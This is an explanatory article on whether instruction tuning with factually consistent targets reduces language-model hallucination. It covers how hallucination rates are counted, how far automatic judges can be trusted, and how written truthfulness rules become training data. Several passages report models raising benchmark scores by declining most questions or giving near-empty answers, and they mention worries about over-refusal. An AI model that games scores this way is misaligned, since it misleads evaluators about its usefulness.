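# Instruction tuning for factual consistency and its effect on how often language models hallucinate

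## Instruction tuning and the two kinds of hallucination

Instruction tuning is a stage in training large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers take a model that can continue a piece of text and train it further on examples that pair an instruction with a good answer. The model can then answer questions, summarise documents and carry out requests. But it still hallucinates, which means it produces statements that are false or that the document in the prompt does not support, and these read as fluently as its correct statements. Researchers have therefore tried to reduce hallucination by making every answer in the examples factually consistent, meaning that it agrees with a supplied text or with the facts of the world. How well this can work depends on what the training rewards and on the kind of hallucination.

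### What a base model does

Training begins with predicting the next token in a very large body of text. A token is a chunk of text, often a whole word and sometimes a piece of one. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the scale as trillions of tokens. One public corpus, Dolma, holds three trillion, and 85.3% of it comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model. Given any stretch of text, a base model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program can then generate text by drawing one token, appending it and repeating.

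None of this makes the model answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two models on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, continued the text with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, John McCain, internet gambling law, and finally a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through instruction tuning and the later training stages, replied in two sentences that Bush was president and served from January 2001 to January 2009.

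Both outputs contain the right name. The base model already had the fact, and the visible difference is in the form of the answer and where it stopped. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call base models "completion machines" and describe instruction tuning as a way to unlock abilities acquired in pre-training. This is the usual view, and it implies that most of what a chatbot can truthfully state about the world without looking anything up comes from pre-training.

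### What the training loss rewards

An instruction-tuning data set is a list of pairs. In each pair, $x$ is the prompt, including any document that comes with the instruction, and $y$ is the target answer, which a person or another model has written. If the answer consists of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, the loss for that pair is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

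Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to the next token of the target, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. Training changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss over all the pairs.

This is the pre-training loss applied to new data. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) describes instruction tuning as ordinary language-model training on pairs of instructions and responses. The one common modification is a mask that sets the loss to zero on the prompt, so the sum covers only the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the mask is used because the model should learn to respond to users' questions, and effort spent predicting those questions is wasted.

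Suppose a target answer gives a mountaineer's year of birth as 1931, and the year is one token. If the model assigns that token a probability of 0.9, the formula gives a loss of about 0.11; if it assigns 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The gradient that raises the model's score for the token is proportional to one minus the probability, so it is roughly ten times as large in the second case (0.99 against 0.10).

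The loss formula does not take into account whether 1931 is correct or whether the model had any way to arrive at it. The person who wrote the answer may have looked the year up in an encyclopedia, while the model has no record of the man at all. Such a model might spread its probability evenly over a hundred possible years, which is about right for something it cannot recall. The loss is still high, and it falls only as "1931" becomes more probable after that question. Probability given to any other answer raises the loss equally, whether that answer is a true paraphrase, an "I don't know" or a fabrication.

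So instruction tuning rewards a model for reproducing the target, whether or not the model has grounds for it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) made this point earlier about summarisation systems in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They wrote that training a system to maximise the likelihood of a reference summary, word by word, "does not necessarily reward models for being faithful". A summary could contradict its source and still have a fairly high likelihood.

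### Where instruction tuning stands in the order of training

Language models are usually trained in four stages. Pre-training gives the model its language and most of its facts. Instruction tuning teaches it to treat a prompt as a request and to answer in a suitable format. Preference tuning then trains the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better, to make it favour answers like the better one, usually through direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

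Real pipelines blur the last two stages. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described the best-known early recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They first tuned GPT-3 on answers written by their labelers, then used the labelers' rankings of the model's outputs for reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the outputs of the resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses RL to train on preferences. Lambert classes it as preference tuning and reserves the last stage for tasks whose answers a program can verify.

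Instruction tuning moves the model, token by token, towards one particular answer, whereas RLHF, as Lambert explains, compares whole answers and includes examples of what to avoid. A standard instruction-tuning set contains no answers labelled as hallucinations, so the model can learn what makes an answer good only by imitating good ones.

A finished chatbot has gone through several training stages in sequence, so its performance shows little about the effect of any one of them. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, attribute the rise in Meta's Llama 2 score from 50.18 to 64.14 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, to fine-tuning. But they cite the same Llama 2 source as an example of RLHF, so the gain cannot count as evidence for instruction tuning alone. Isolating the effect of instruction tuning requires an experiment that holds the other stages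 fixed.

### Faithful to a text, or true of the world

Suppose a user asks for a one-line summary of an article that says, "The Eiffel Tower opened to the public in 1899 and drew large crowds." The correct year is 1889. Four summaries are possible.

| Summary | Does the article support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The tower drew large crowds. | Yes | Yes |
| The tower opened in 1899. | Yes | No |
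| The tower opened in 1889. | No | Yes |
| The tower opened in 1909. | No | No |

A faithfulness error is a statement that the supplied text does not support, and a factuality error is a statement that is false about the world. The summary with 1899 is faithful to a false source, so it commits only a factuality error. The summary with 1889 commits only a faithfulness error, and the one with 1909 commits both. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the two by what counts as the "fact", which is knowledge of the outside world for factuality and information in the user's input, the context or the text generated so far for faithfulness.

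Whether 1889 counts as an error depends on the task. A reader who wants to learn about the tower will want that date, but a lawyer who wants a summary of a witness statement needs the date the witness gave, even if it is wrong. Maynez and colleagues faced the same question in their study of news summaries. One article on the London mayoral race never mentioned the year of the election, but the journalist's summary and one system's output both correctly supplied "2016". The researchers found no consensus in the field on whether to tolerate such additions, and favored accepting them where they are true and improve the summary.

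Papers on hallucination use two similar terms with nearly opposite meanings, so the terms are easy to confuse when comparing papers. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), a "factual hallucination" is content that is correct but absent from the source, like the 1889 above. In newer surveys, including *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a "factuality hallucination" is content that conflicts with world knowledge. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the lack of a unified scheme among the main obstacles to benchmarking.

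"Faithfulness" also varies in meaning. Huang and colleagues apply it to a model that answers "Paris" when the user asked for a translation of the question, and also to logical errors in a derivation. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) defines faithfulness hallucination as failure to follow the user's instructions or constraints. On that definition, any successful instruction tuning reduces hallucination almost automatically, whether or not the model invents less content. If faithfulness means only that the supplied text supports the output, experiments are needed to determine whether instruction tuning reduces hallucination. "Hallucination" by itself covers any faithfulness or factuality error that a model states as if it were correct.

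### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that a model will learn to be factually consistent if its target answers are. Tonmoy, Zaman and colleagues (2024) assume a version of this in *A Comprehensive Survey of Hallucination Mitigation Techniques in Large Language Models*. They write that supervised fine-tuning, another name for instruction tuning, "eventually increases the faithfulness" of outputs, and that data quality is the most important concern.

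There is decent reason to expect this, since models do pick up bad habits from their training targets. In a study by Maynez and colleagues, trained annotators checked summaries of 500 BBC articles, some written by journalists and others by four systems trained on such summaries. They found content that the article did not support in 76.9% of the human summaries and in 73.1% to 79.3% of the systems' summaries, depending on the system. The journalists had mostly added background from outside the article, and so had the systems, at a slightly lower rate. The journalists presumably knew what they were adding, but the systems had learned to add background without the knowledge to get it right, and more than 90% of their additions from outside the article were wrong.

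Cleaner targets should weaken that habit, but they may do less to reduce another fault in the same data, distortion of the article's own content. Such distortions, like turning a candidate into a former mayor, appeared in 7.4% of the human summaries and 16.9% to 19.9% of the systems' summaries, so the targets do not explain many of the systems' errors of this kind. *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) cites similar work on dialogue, in which models like GPT-2 hallucinated at a higher rate than their training data. These systems are small by present standards, and the BBC study did not retrain its systems on corrected summaries, so it supports the hypothesis without testing it directly.

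The main issue is where the model could find the grounds for a consistent answer. For a summary, they are all in the prompt. The model can work out a faithful target from the article, and relying on the text may well be the simplest way to predict many such targets. For a question without a document, the annotator can check every claim against an encyclopedia and write a true answer that the model may still have to guess. True targets therefore don't guarantee anything about how the model arrives at them, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites evidence that training on new facts can even increase hallucination.

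One thing the training could change is the model's attention to a source, meaning how strongly a supplied text governs the answer. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) notes that this text may conflict with what the model stored during pre-training. One method in the survey by Tonmoy and colleagues uses that conflict to train models. It pairs texts that contradict reality with answers that are faithful to the text but false, so the model has to rely on the text instead of recall. Such training could improve summaries of accurate documents, but it would also make the model repeat a source's errors, such as 1899, more reliably.

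Instruction tuning could also change how a model recalls stored facts. After pre-training, a model retrieves some facts under one wording of a question but not another, and practice in answering might make retrieval more consistent. This is a more modest aim than teaching the model new facts, though both can be called training for factuality.

Instruction tuning could instead change how readily a model abstains, or declines to give a fact. Huang and colleagues observe that conventional instruction tuning makes the model complete every response and gives it no way to express uncertainty, so it tends to fabricate answers to questions beyond its knowledge. Because the loss treats "I don't know" like any other string of tokens, a data set can teach that answer just as easily. A model that abstains more often will make fewer false statements even if it has learned no new facts, but it may also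 withhold answers that it would have got right.

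## How the frequency of hallucination is counted

Tests treat abstentions differently, so a model that abstains more often may get a lower hallucination rate on one test but not on another. Some tests mark whole answers as right or wrong, while others count the individual claims in each answer. Two published rates for the same model can therefore differ by a factor of ten or more, even if both were counted correctly.

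### Short questions with one right answer

The simplest tests ask for a date, a name or a number. In OpenAI's SimpleQA, for example, the model answers without access to the web. A grading model then compares the answer with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. According to *Introducing SimpleQA*, an ideal model answers as many questions correctly as possible and gives few wrong answers.

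Let $c$, $w$ and $a$ be the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Three different rates follow from them:

$$r_{\text{all}} = \frac{w}{c+w+a} \qquad r_{\text{attempted}} = \frac{w}{c+w} \qquad r_{\text{missed}} = \frac{w}{w+a}$$

One measure of hallucination is the share of all questions that the model answers falsely. A second is the share of its answers that are false, leaving out questions it declined to answer. A third is limited to questions the model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining.

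OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives SimpleQA results for two models. The older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%.

| Rate | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong / all questions | 75% | 26% |
| Wrong / attempted questions | 75.8% | 54.2% |
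| Wrong / (wrong + abstained) | 98.7% | 33.3% |

The newer model's rate is about a third of the older one's by the first and third measures, but more than two thirds by the second. All three measures can appear in print as "the hallucination rate". OpenAI uses that name for the first, while Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) use it for the third in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 expert-level questions, with partially correct answers added to the denominator.

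The newer model answered slightly fewer questions correctly than o4-mini, but its share of wrong answers was 49 points lower and its share of abstentions 51 points higher. The error rate over attempted questions helps show whether a model abstains on the questions it would otherwise get wrong. If o4-mini had abstained at random on half of the questions, its error rate over all questions would have halved, but its error rate over attempted questions would have stayed at 75.8%. The newer model's error rate over attempted questions was 54.2%, which suggests that it abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

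The third rate can rise even when a model gives more correct answers and no more false ones. Out of every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini now abstains on 52 and gets 26 wrong. If it learned the answers to 20 of those 52 and still got the same 26 wrong, the rate would rise from 33.3% (26 out of 78) to 44.8% (26 out of 58), because the denominator excludes correct answers.

Jackson and colleagues also report a single score, the Omniscience Index, which is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100. The SimpleQA figures would give o4-mini a score of −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini a score of −4. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. Publishing $c$, $w$ and $a$ themselves is safer, since a reader can calculate every other figure from them.

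### Long answers split into claims

A biography usually mixes true and false statements, so marking it right or wrong as a whole loses most of the information. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, therefore counted individual claims. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages, and excluded refusals. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information, and human annotators corrected the lists. Other annotators then marked each claim as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the prompt.

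For an answer $y$ with the list of claims $A_y$, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } A_y \text{ that the source supports}}{|A_y|}$$

and a model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answered. This is a supported-claim share. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim and has a language model judge whether the claim is true.

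Subtracting the score from 100% does not give a hallucination rate, because the remainder includes irrelevant claims as well as unsupported ones. For ChatGPT, the remainder is 41.7%, of which about 32 points are unsupported claims and the other 10 are irrelevant ones. Unsupported claims are also not always false. Of 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI that Min and colleagues examined closely, five were subjective remarks and three were annotation errors.

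Later tests keep the same sequence of splitting, searching and judging. *ElementCheck* (2026) lists several, including SAFE, which checks claims with web searches, and VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims. A true claim with no retrieved support gets the same mark as a false one, so the choice of evidence has a large effect on the score. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues used VeriScore to compare models trained by five methods for improving factuality. When they checked the biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty points for models that wrote at length, and the ranking of the methods changed.

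### How length and refusals distort claim-based scores

Longer answers tend to score worse even when the same model writes them. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that 94.5% of claims were supported in biographies of 100 words, 92.2% in those of 200 words and 90.5% in those of around 500. The unsupported share thus rises from 5.5% to 9.5% with no change in the model's knowledge. Min and colleagues also found that later claims within a single biography were less accurate. They suggest that writers mention well-documented facts such as nationality first, and that early errors lead to further ones.

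Training that only shortens answers can look as if it reduces hallucination. The score, which is the percentage of claims that are supported, can also hide a large difference in length. Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two instruction-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA, both scored around 40% in the automatic evaluation by Min and colleagues. But Alpaca made about 17 claims per biography and Vicuna about 46, so roughly 10 of Alpaca's claims were unsupported, compared with 27 of Vicuna's. Vicuna also made more than twice as many supported claims.

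VeriScore tries to correct for brevity by adding a measure of recall. As *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets out, an answer with $S$ supported claims out of $T$ gets

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

where $K$ is the number of correct claims that one would expect in a good answer. With $K = 20$, an answer of four claims, all supported, has perfect precision $P$ but a recall $R_K$ of only 0.2, so its $F_1$ is 0.33. An answer of thirty claims with twenty supported gets 0.80. The weak point is $K$, which testers usually set to the median number of claims among the models under comparison. Amatya and colleagues found that adding or removing models could shift the score of identical answers by more than 0.1.

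Recall of this kind also rewards padding, because any true claim counts whether or not it answers the question. When Amatya and colleagues filtered out irrelevant claims, the share of supported claims from models that wrote at length fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on general fact-seeking instructions. The corrected score still does not measure whether the important facts are present. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) notes that most work on long answers has measured precision, and that fewer tests compare an answer with a list of facts it should contain.

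Refusals raise a separate problem, since an answer with no claims has a supported-claim share of zero divided by zero. Someone has to choose a value for it. FActScore leaves refusals out of the average. The published counts show what the other choices would have done:

| Treatment of a refusal | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | ChatGPT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as 0% supported | 42.3% | 50.0% | 7.7 points |
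| Left out | 42.5% | 58.3% | 15.8 points |
| Counts as 100% supported | 42.8% | 64.2% | 21.4 points |

ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts and InstructGPT 0.5%, so the lead nearly triples from the first row to the last. The counting rule can have a much larger effect. FAITH, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, produced a model that answered long-form prompts with a word or a single sentence, often containing no claim that VeriScore could extract. On the general instructions, the model's supported-claim share was 10.1% when the researchers counted answers without claims as zero and 78.1% when they left them out.

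Counting a refusal as perfect makes sense if the purpose is to count false statements, because a refusal contains none. In the rate over all questions, a refusal therefore counts as zero, as a correct answer does. For some prompts, a refusal is also the only right response. In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) ask models to describe the famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, whose lives did not overlap. But counting refusals as perfect is a mistake on ordinary questions, because a model that declines to answer all of them gets full marks.

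HALoGEN separates the two cases. It has 10,923 prompts in nine tasks, six in which a model should respond and three in which it should decline, and it reports three numbers:

- The response ratio is the share of prompts that the model answers.
- The hallucination score is the average share of unsupported claims in the answers it gives.
- The utility score gives each answer on a response task one minus its share of unsupported claims, and each refusal zero. On the tasks where the model should decline, a refusal earns one and any answer earns zero.

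On biographies, Meta's Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B have almost the same hallucination score, 0.34 and 0.35. But Llama 2 answered only 65% of the prompts and Llama 3 answered 98%, so their utility scores are 0.43 and 0.64. The hallucination score alone doesn't show this difference. Utility still doesn't measure coverage, as Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge, so a biography consisting of one true sentence would get the highest possible score.

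### Summaries and answers checked against a document

Tests of faithfulness give the model a text and check the output against that text alone. The best-known ranking comes from Vectara, a software company. Its current version has over 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. The prompt instructs each model to summarise an article using only the information in the passage. A detection model called HHEM scores each summary between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of the summaries produced by the model that score below 0.5. Vectara also publishes the answer rate and the average summary length, because a model could improve its hallucination rate by declining difficult articles.

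The unit here is the whole summary, so a summary with one unsupported detail counts the same as one with ten. Longer summaries are therefore more likely to be counted as hallucinated, even if the share of unsupported claims is the same. If each claim had an independent 1% chance of being unsupported, 4.9% of five-claim summaries would contain at least one unsupported claim, compared with 18.2% of twenty-claim summaries. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that a model can also avoid unsupported claims by copying sentences from the article.

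Those researchers, several of them from Vectara, built a second test called FaithJudge. It uses articles for which people have already marked the hallucinations in other models' summaries. The judge model, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, receives these marked summaries before it assesses a new summary of the same article. The test also covers descriptions written from business data and answers to questions about passages.

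The two tests give o3-mini-high very different hallucination rates. The rate is 0.8% in a copy of Vectara's earlier table from August 2025, hosted by Ecosyste.ms, and 12.52% in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025). Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of material. FaithJudge's summarization task uses articles on which automatic detectors had often disagreed, and for the other tasks the researchers removed every source on which no earlier model had hallucinated. FaithJudge also counts invalid responses as hallucinations. Users can't infer from either figure how often the model will hallucinate on their own documents.

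### How far automatic judges agree with people

Nearly all of these tests now use a language model as the judge, and it usually judges short answers well. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 99 of 100 trivia questions, and the one disagreement was over an answer containing "I don't know". In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), a Gemini judge and human annotators agreed on all 200 cases when they only had to tell refusals from hallucinations. Agreement dropped to between 83% and 86% on finer distinctions.

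Judges can also make one kind of error more often than another. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini with human labels on 1,853 answers from TruthfulQA. The judge agreed with the human labels on 95.3% of the answers and missed fewer than 1% of the wrong ones, but it marked 8.5% of the correct ones as wrong, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. A model that has learned to hedge could therefore have correct answers counted as wrong. Amatya and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o with another model as the judge changed up to a third of the labels on the same benchmark.

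Long answers also have to be split into claims, a step that can fail on its own. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), the most detailed recent check of this step, reports a manual review of 410 extracted claims. Only one misstated the original answer, though 13 made no sense without their context. Even accurate splitting may not be repeatable. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, fewer than half yielded identical lists of claims.

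Two people also labeled 300 claims. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% of them, while the two people had agreed on 78% before settling their differences. On claims where both people agreed from the start, VeriScore was right on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It is therefore more likely to underestimate the share of supported claims than to overestimate it.

A judge may also score one model more accurately than another. The best automatic estimator in the FActScore study came within half a point of the human score for ChatGPT but was off by almost ten points for PerplexityAI. The same problem could affect any comparison of a model before and after training, since training may change the style of its answers as well as their accuracy.

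Judging a claim against a document is harder than grading a trivia answer. Ravichander and colleagues report 91% agreement with human labels on claims from summaries and 92% on claims from simplified texts. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), several judges agreed with one annotator on 80.4% to 90.2% of claims, and GPT-5.2 flagged as unsupported 12 claims that the annotator accepted.

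Tamber and colleagues score judges on difficult summaries by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries a judge catches and the share of faithful ones it passes. Guessing gives 50%. FaithJudge reaches 84.0%, against 68.8% for the best earlier method on the same summaries. It caught 322 of 396 hallucinated summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones. With those error rates, a model that hallucinated in 20% of its summaries would show a measured rate of 26.9%. If training halved the true rate to 10%, the measured rate would fall by only a quarter, to 20.1%.

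Human labels can also be wrong. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people re-examined cases from two summarisation data sets in which a language model had disagreed with the existing label. They chose "hallucination" in 83% of the cases from one set and 73% from the other. The models' measured accuracy rose under the corrected labels, which suggests that some apparent errors by model judges are mistakes by the human annotators.

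### What a fair before-and-after comparison holds fixed

Ideally, an experimenter would test whether factually consistent training answers reduce hallucination by tuning the same base model twice on the same instructions, changing only the answers. Published methods seldom allow this comparison. The five methods that Amatya and colleagues examined had each used a different base model, training set, evaluation set, judge and metric, so the team retrained all five from the same starting model before comparing them.

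The prompts must also match, including any instruction about uncertainty. The AA-Omniscience prompt includes an instruction that abstaining is better than answering wrongly, which many other tests leave out. The choice of questions matters just as much. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the starting model in the study by Amatya and colleagues, declined 81% of SimpleQA questions but only 11% of TruthfulQA questions. In the FActScore study, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

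Answer length is harder to control because tuning changes it. An experimenter can set the same word limit for both versions and check that they keep to it. Otherwise, the report should give the number of supported and unsupported claims per answer, so readers can see whether the tuned version removed false claims or simply wrote less.

Abstention also needs careful handling. In the reproduction, the SimpleQA score of the published model for KnowRL, one of the five methods, rose from 2.00 to 5.71, but the metric excluded refusals and the model declined most of the questions. Scoring both versions only on questions that both attempted would remove the advantage gained by declining. The experimenter should then count the questions that the earlier version answered correctly and the tuned version declined.

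## From a written guideline to a trained behaviour

Developers write rules about factual claims in ordinary language, for example "do not add facts that the source does not contain". Training uses target answers, rankings or scores, so developers have to convert the rule into one of these before it can affect the model. People can write and rank answers according to the rule. A model can also revise its own answers to fit the rule, a second model can grade them, or a program can check them if the task is simple enough.

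A small example shows what each method does with the rule. Suppose a notice reads, "The Riverside library will close on Monday for roof repairs. The council expects the work to take three weeks." A user asks for a one-sentence summary, and there are two candidate answers:

- Bad: "The Riverside library, built in 1962, will close on Monday for roof repairs that the council expects to take three weeks."
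- Good: "The Riverside library will close on Monday for roof repairs that the council expects to take three weeks."

The library may well date from 1962, but the notice does not give the year, so the bad answer contains a faithfulness error.

### Instructions to the people who write and rank answers

A labeler who has read the rule can write the good answer as a target for instruction tuning. If the labeler instead ranks the two answers, preference tuning can also make the date less probable.

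OpenAI used both kinds of data to train InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, whose written answers to about 13,000 prompts formed the instruction-tuning set. The contractors also ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used its scores for reinforcement learning.

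The labelers worked from written instructions on truthfulness. On tasks such as summarisation, the output should use only information from the input, "not making up details that are not part of the input description". This is almost the same as the rule in the library example. The instructions also cover false premises. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should correct the premise, not just call the matter unclear.

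However, that wording comes from the instructions for the final evaluation. While producing the training data, labelers ranked helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI reversed this order only for the evaluation. A labeler who puts helpfulness first might prefer the summary with "1962" because it contains more information. Under the evaluation instructions, the same labeler should normally prefer the summary without it. Even then, labelers may prefer a slightly less truthful answer if it is much more helpful and doesn't concern a high-stakes area such as medicine or law.

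Ouyang and colleagues were looking for ways to prioritise truthfulness in some of the training, particularly by teaching the model to refuse. They worried that this would make the model refuse harmless requests too.

The training signal for the rule is also quite noisy. Training labelers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, and reward models predicted labelers' preferences with about the same accuracy. OpenAI chose its labelers for their agreement with the researchers' rankings and their handling of sensitive content, and none of its four selection criteria tested fact-checking. It also changed the instructions during the project, so InstructGPT's training data reflect several versions of the guideline.

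### The fall in invented content

On closed-domain tasks, where the answer should use only the supplied text, labellers found invented information in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's. These are old models, and part of the gap probably has little to do with truthfulness. As a base model, GPT-3 may continue the supplied text instead of summarising it, which adds information. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written for InstructGPT probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

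The company's announcement of January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, also gives figures for a model that had only the supervised training, meaning instruction tuning on the labelers' written answers:

| Model | Hallucination rate (lower is better) | TruthfulQA score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 0.224 |
| Supervised training only | 7.8% | 0.206 |
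| InstructGPT | 17.2% | 0.413 |

The announcement gives InstructGPT's rate as 17.2%, somewhat below the paper's 21%, but the order of the three models is more informative than the exact values. The whole reduction came from training on written answers. InstructGPT invented content more than twice as often as the supervised model, yet labelers preferred its answers. Ranking answers by overall quality therefore doesn't necessarily reward faithfulness, as one might expect when labelers put helpfulness first.

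The table does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the increase, because the two models differ in other ways. The supervised model was trained for 16 passes over the written answers. The starting model for reinforcement learning was trained for only two, with 10% general pre-training text mixed in, and InstructGPT kept training on such text during reinforcement learning. Either the smaller number of passes or the pre-training text could have preserved some of the base model's habits.

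Answer length is another possible explanation. The contractors' answers to their own prompts averaged 38 tokens. The hallucination rate counts whole outputs, and a supervised model that learned to be equally brief would have had few opportunities to invent anything in each one.

On TruthfulQA, the supervised model scored slightly below GPT-3, and InstructGPT scored almost twice as high as either. Training on written answers thus seems to have helped the model keep to a supplied text but not avoid common misconceptions. This fits the difference between the two tasks, since only the summarisation prompt contains the facts the model needs.

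Results on SQuADv2, a reading test, are less favourable to the supervised model. Each model had to answer from a passage or reply "Not in background" if the passage did not contain enough information. At 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 scored 64.3, the supervised model 57.7 and InstructGPT 59.9. The score measures overlap with a short reference answer, so wordier answers could explain some of the drop. Still, models that invented fewer details in everyday summaries did not do better on every task that requires keeping to a text.

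### The rule as an instruction in the prompt

A developer can also put the rule directly in the prompt and leave the model as it is. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. Each prompt contained six example questions with answers, and in one version an instruction came before them. It told the model to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The model, the questions and the examples stayed the same, so the comparison isolates the written guideline. These are the results for the models with 175 billion parameters:

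| Model | True, without instruction | True, with instruction | True and informative, without | True and informative, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 43.8% | 25.1% | 24.2% |
| Supervised training only | 51.5% | 85.2% | 27.1% | 20.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, no pre-training text | 75.5% | 94.4% | 75.2% | 58.8% |
| InstructGPT | 71.2% | 61.0% | 68.9% | 31.5% |

All of the supervised model's large apparent gain in truthfulness came from answers that gave no information. Its share of true but uninformative answers rose from 24.4% to 64.6%, while its share of true and informative answers fell. The model with reinforcement learning but no pre-training text had a better tradeoff, with false answers falling from 24.5% to 5.6% and true and informative ones falling by 16.4 points.

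InstructGPT got worse on both measures. With the instruction but without the six examples, 81.5% of its answers were true and 49.4% were both true and informative. So the effect of a written rule can depend heavily on the rest of the prompt, even for a single model.

Newer models can follow much longer lists of rules, though not equally well. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, put twelve principles in the prompt and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grade how well each answer conformed to them, from 1 to 5. GPT-4.1 itself averaged 4.85, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini averaged 4.55, and GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest, averaged 4.10. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 2.90 and violated a principle in 47.3% of the judgements.

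A prompt may also fail to override earlier training. In another test, Bell and colleagues replaced the principle of harmlessness with one of harmfulness and gave the model 500 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The harmlessness score fell only from 4.95 to 4.68, and the model refused 12% of the requests. Harmfulness is an extreme case, but a model trained to give detailed answers might also fail to follow a rule against adding details.

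### Moving the rule from the prompt into the weights

A developer who wants the model to follow the rule without a reminder can use the prompted answers as training data. Let $g$ be the rule and $x$ the user's prompt. The original model, with parameters $\theta$, writes an answer $y$ with the rule in view, and training then fits new parameters $\theta'$ to the same answer with the rule removed:

$$y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid g, x), \qquad L(\theta') = -\log p_{\theta'}(y \mid x)$$

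This is the usual instruction-tuning loss, except that the model wrote its own targets. The training teaches the model to do by default what it could already do when prompted, and adds no new facts about the world.

Bell and colleagues describe two early methods that used this idea in different ways. Anthropic's Constitutional AI has a model criticise and revise answers against one principle at a time, and also uses reinforcement learning. Dromedary (2023) uses only supervised tuning. Its prompts include a few worked examples of how to apply the principles, and the model trains on the answers it produces from those prompts.

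*Reflect* adds a self-check in which the model rates its draft against each principle from 1 to 5, and any rating below 3 triggers a critique and a revision. In the library example, suppose the model has the rule in its prompt but still adds "built in 1962" to its summary. In its critique, it might note that the notice gives no construction date, and it would then remove the date in the revision. The revised summary can serve as a target for supervised tuning, or the draft and the revision can form a pair for preference tuning.

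The model's check of its own draft is the weak point. If the model rates its draft 4 because it overlooked the date, the bad answer becomes the training target. Bell and colleagues found that self-ratings tended to err in the other direction, flagging violations that the GPT-4.1 judge did not flag. Those errors lead to unnecessary revisions.

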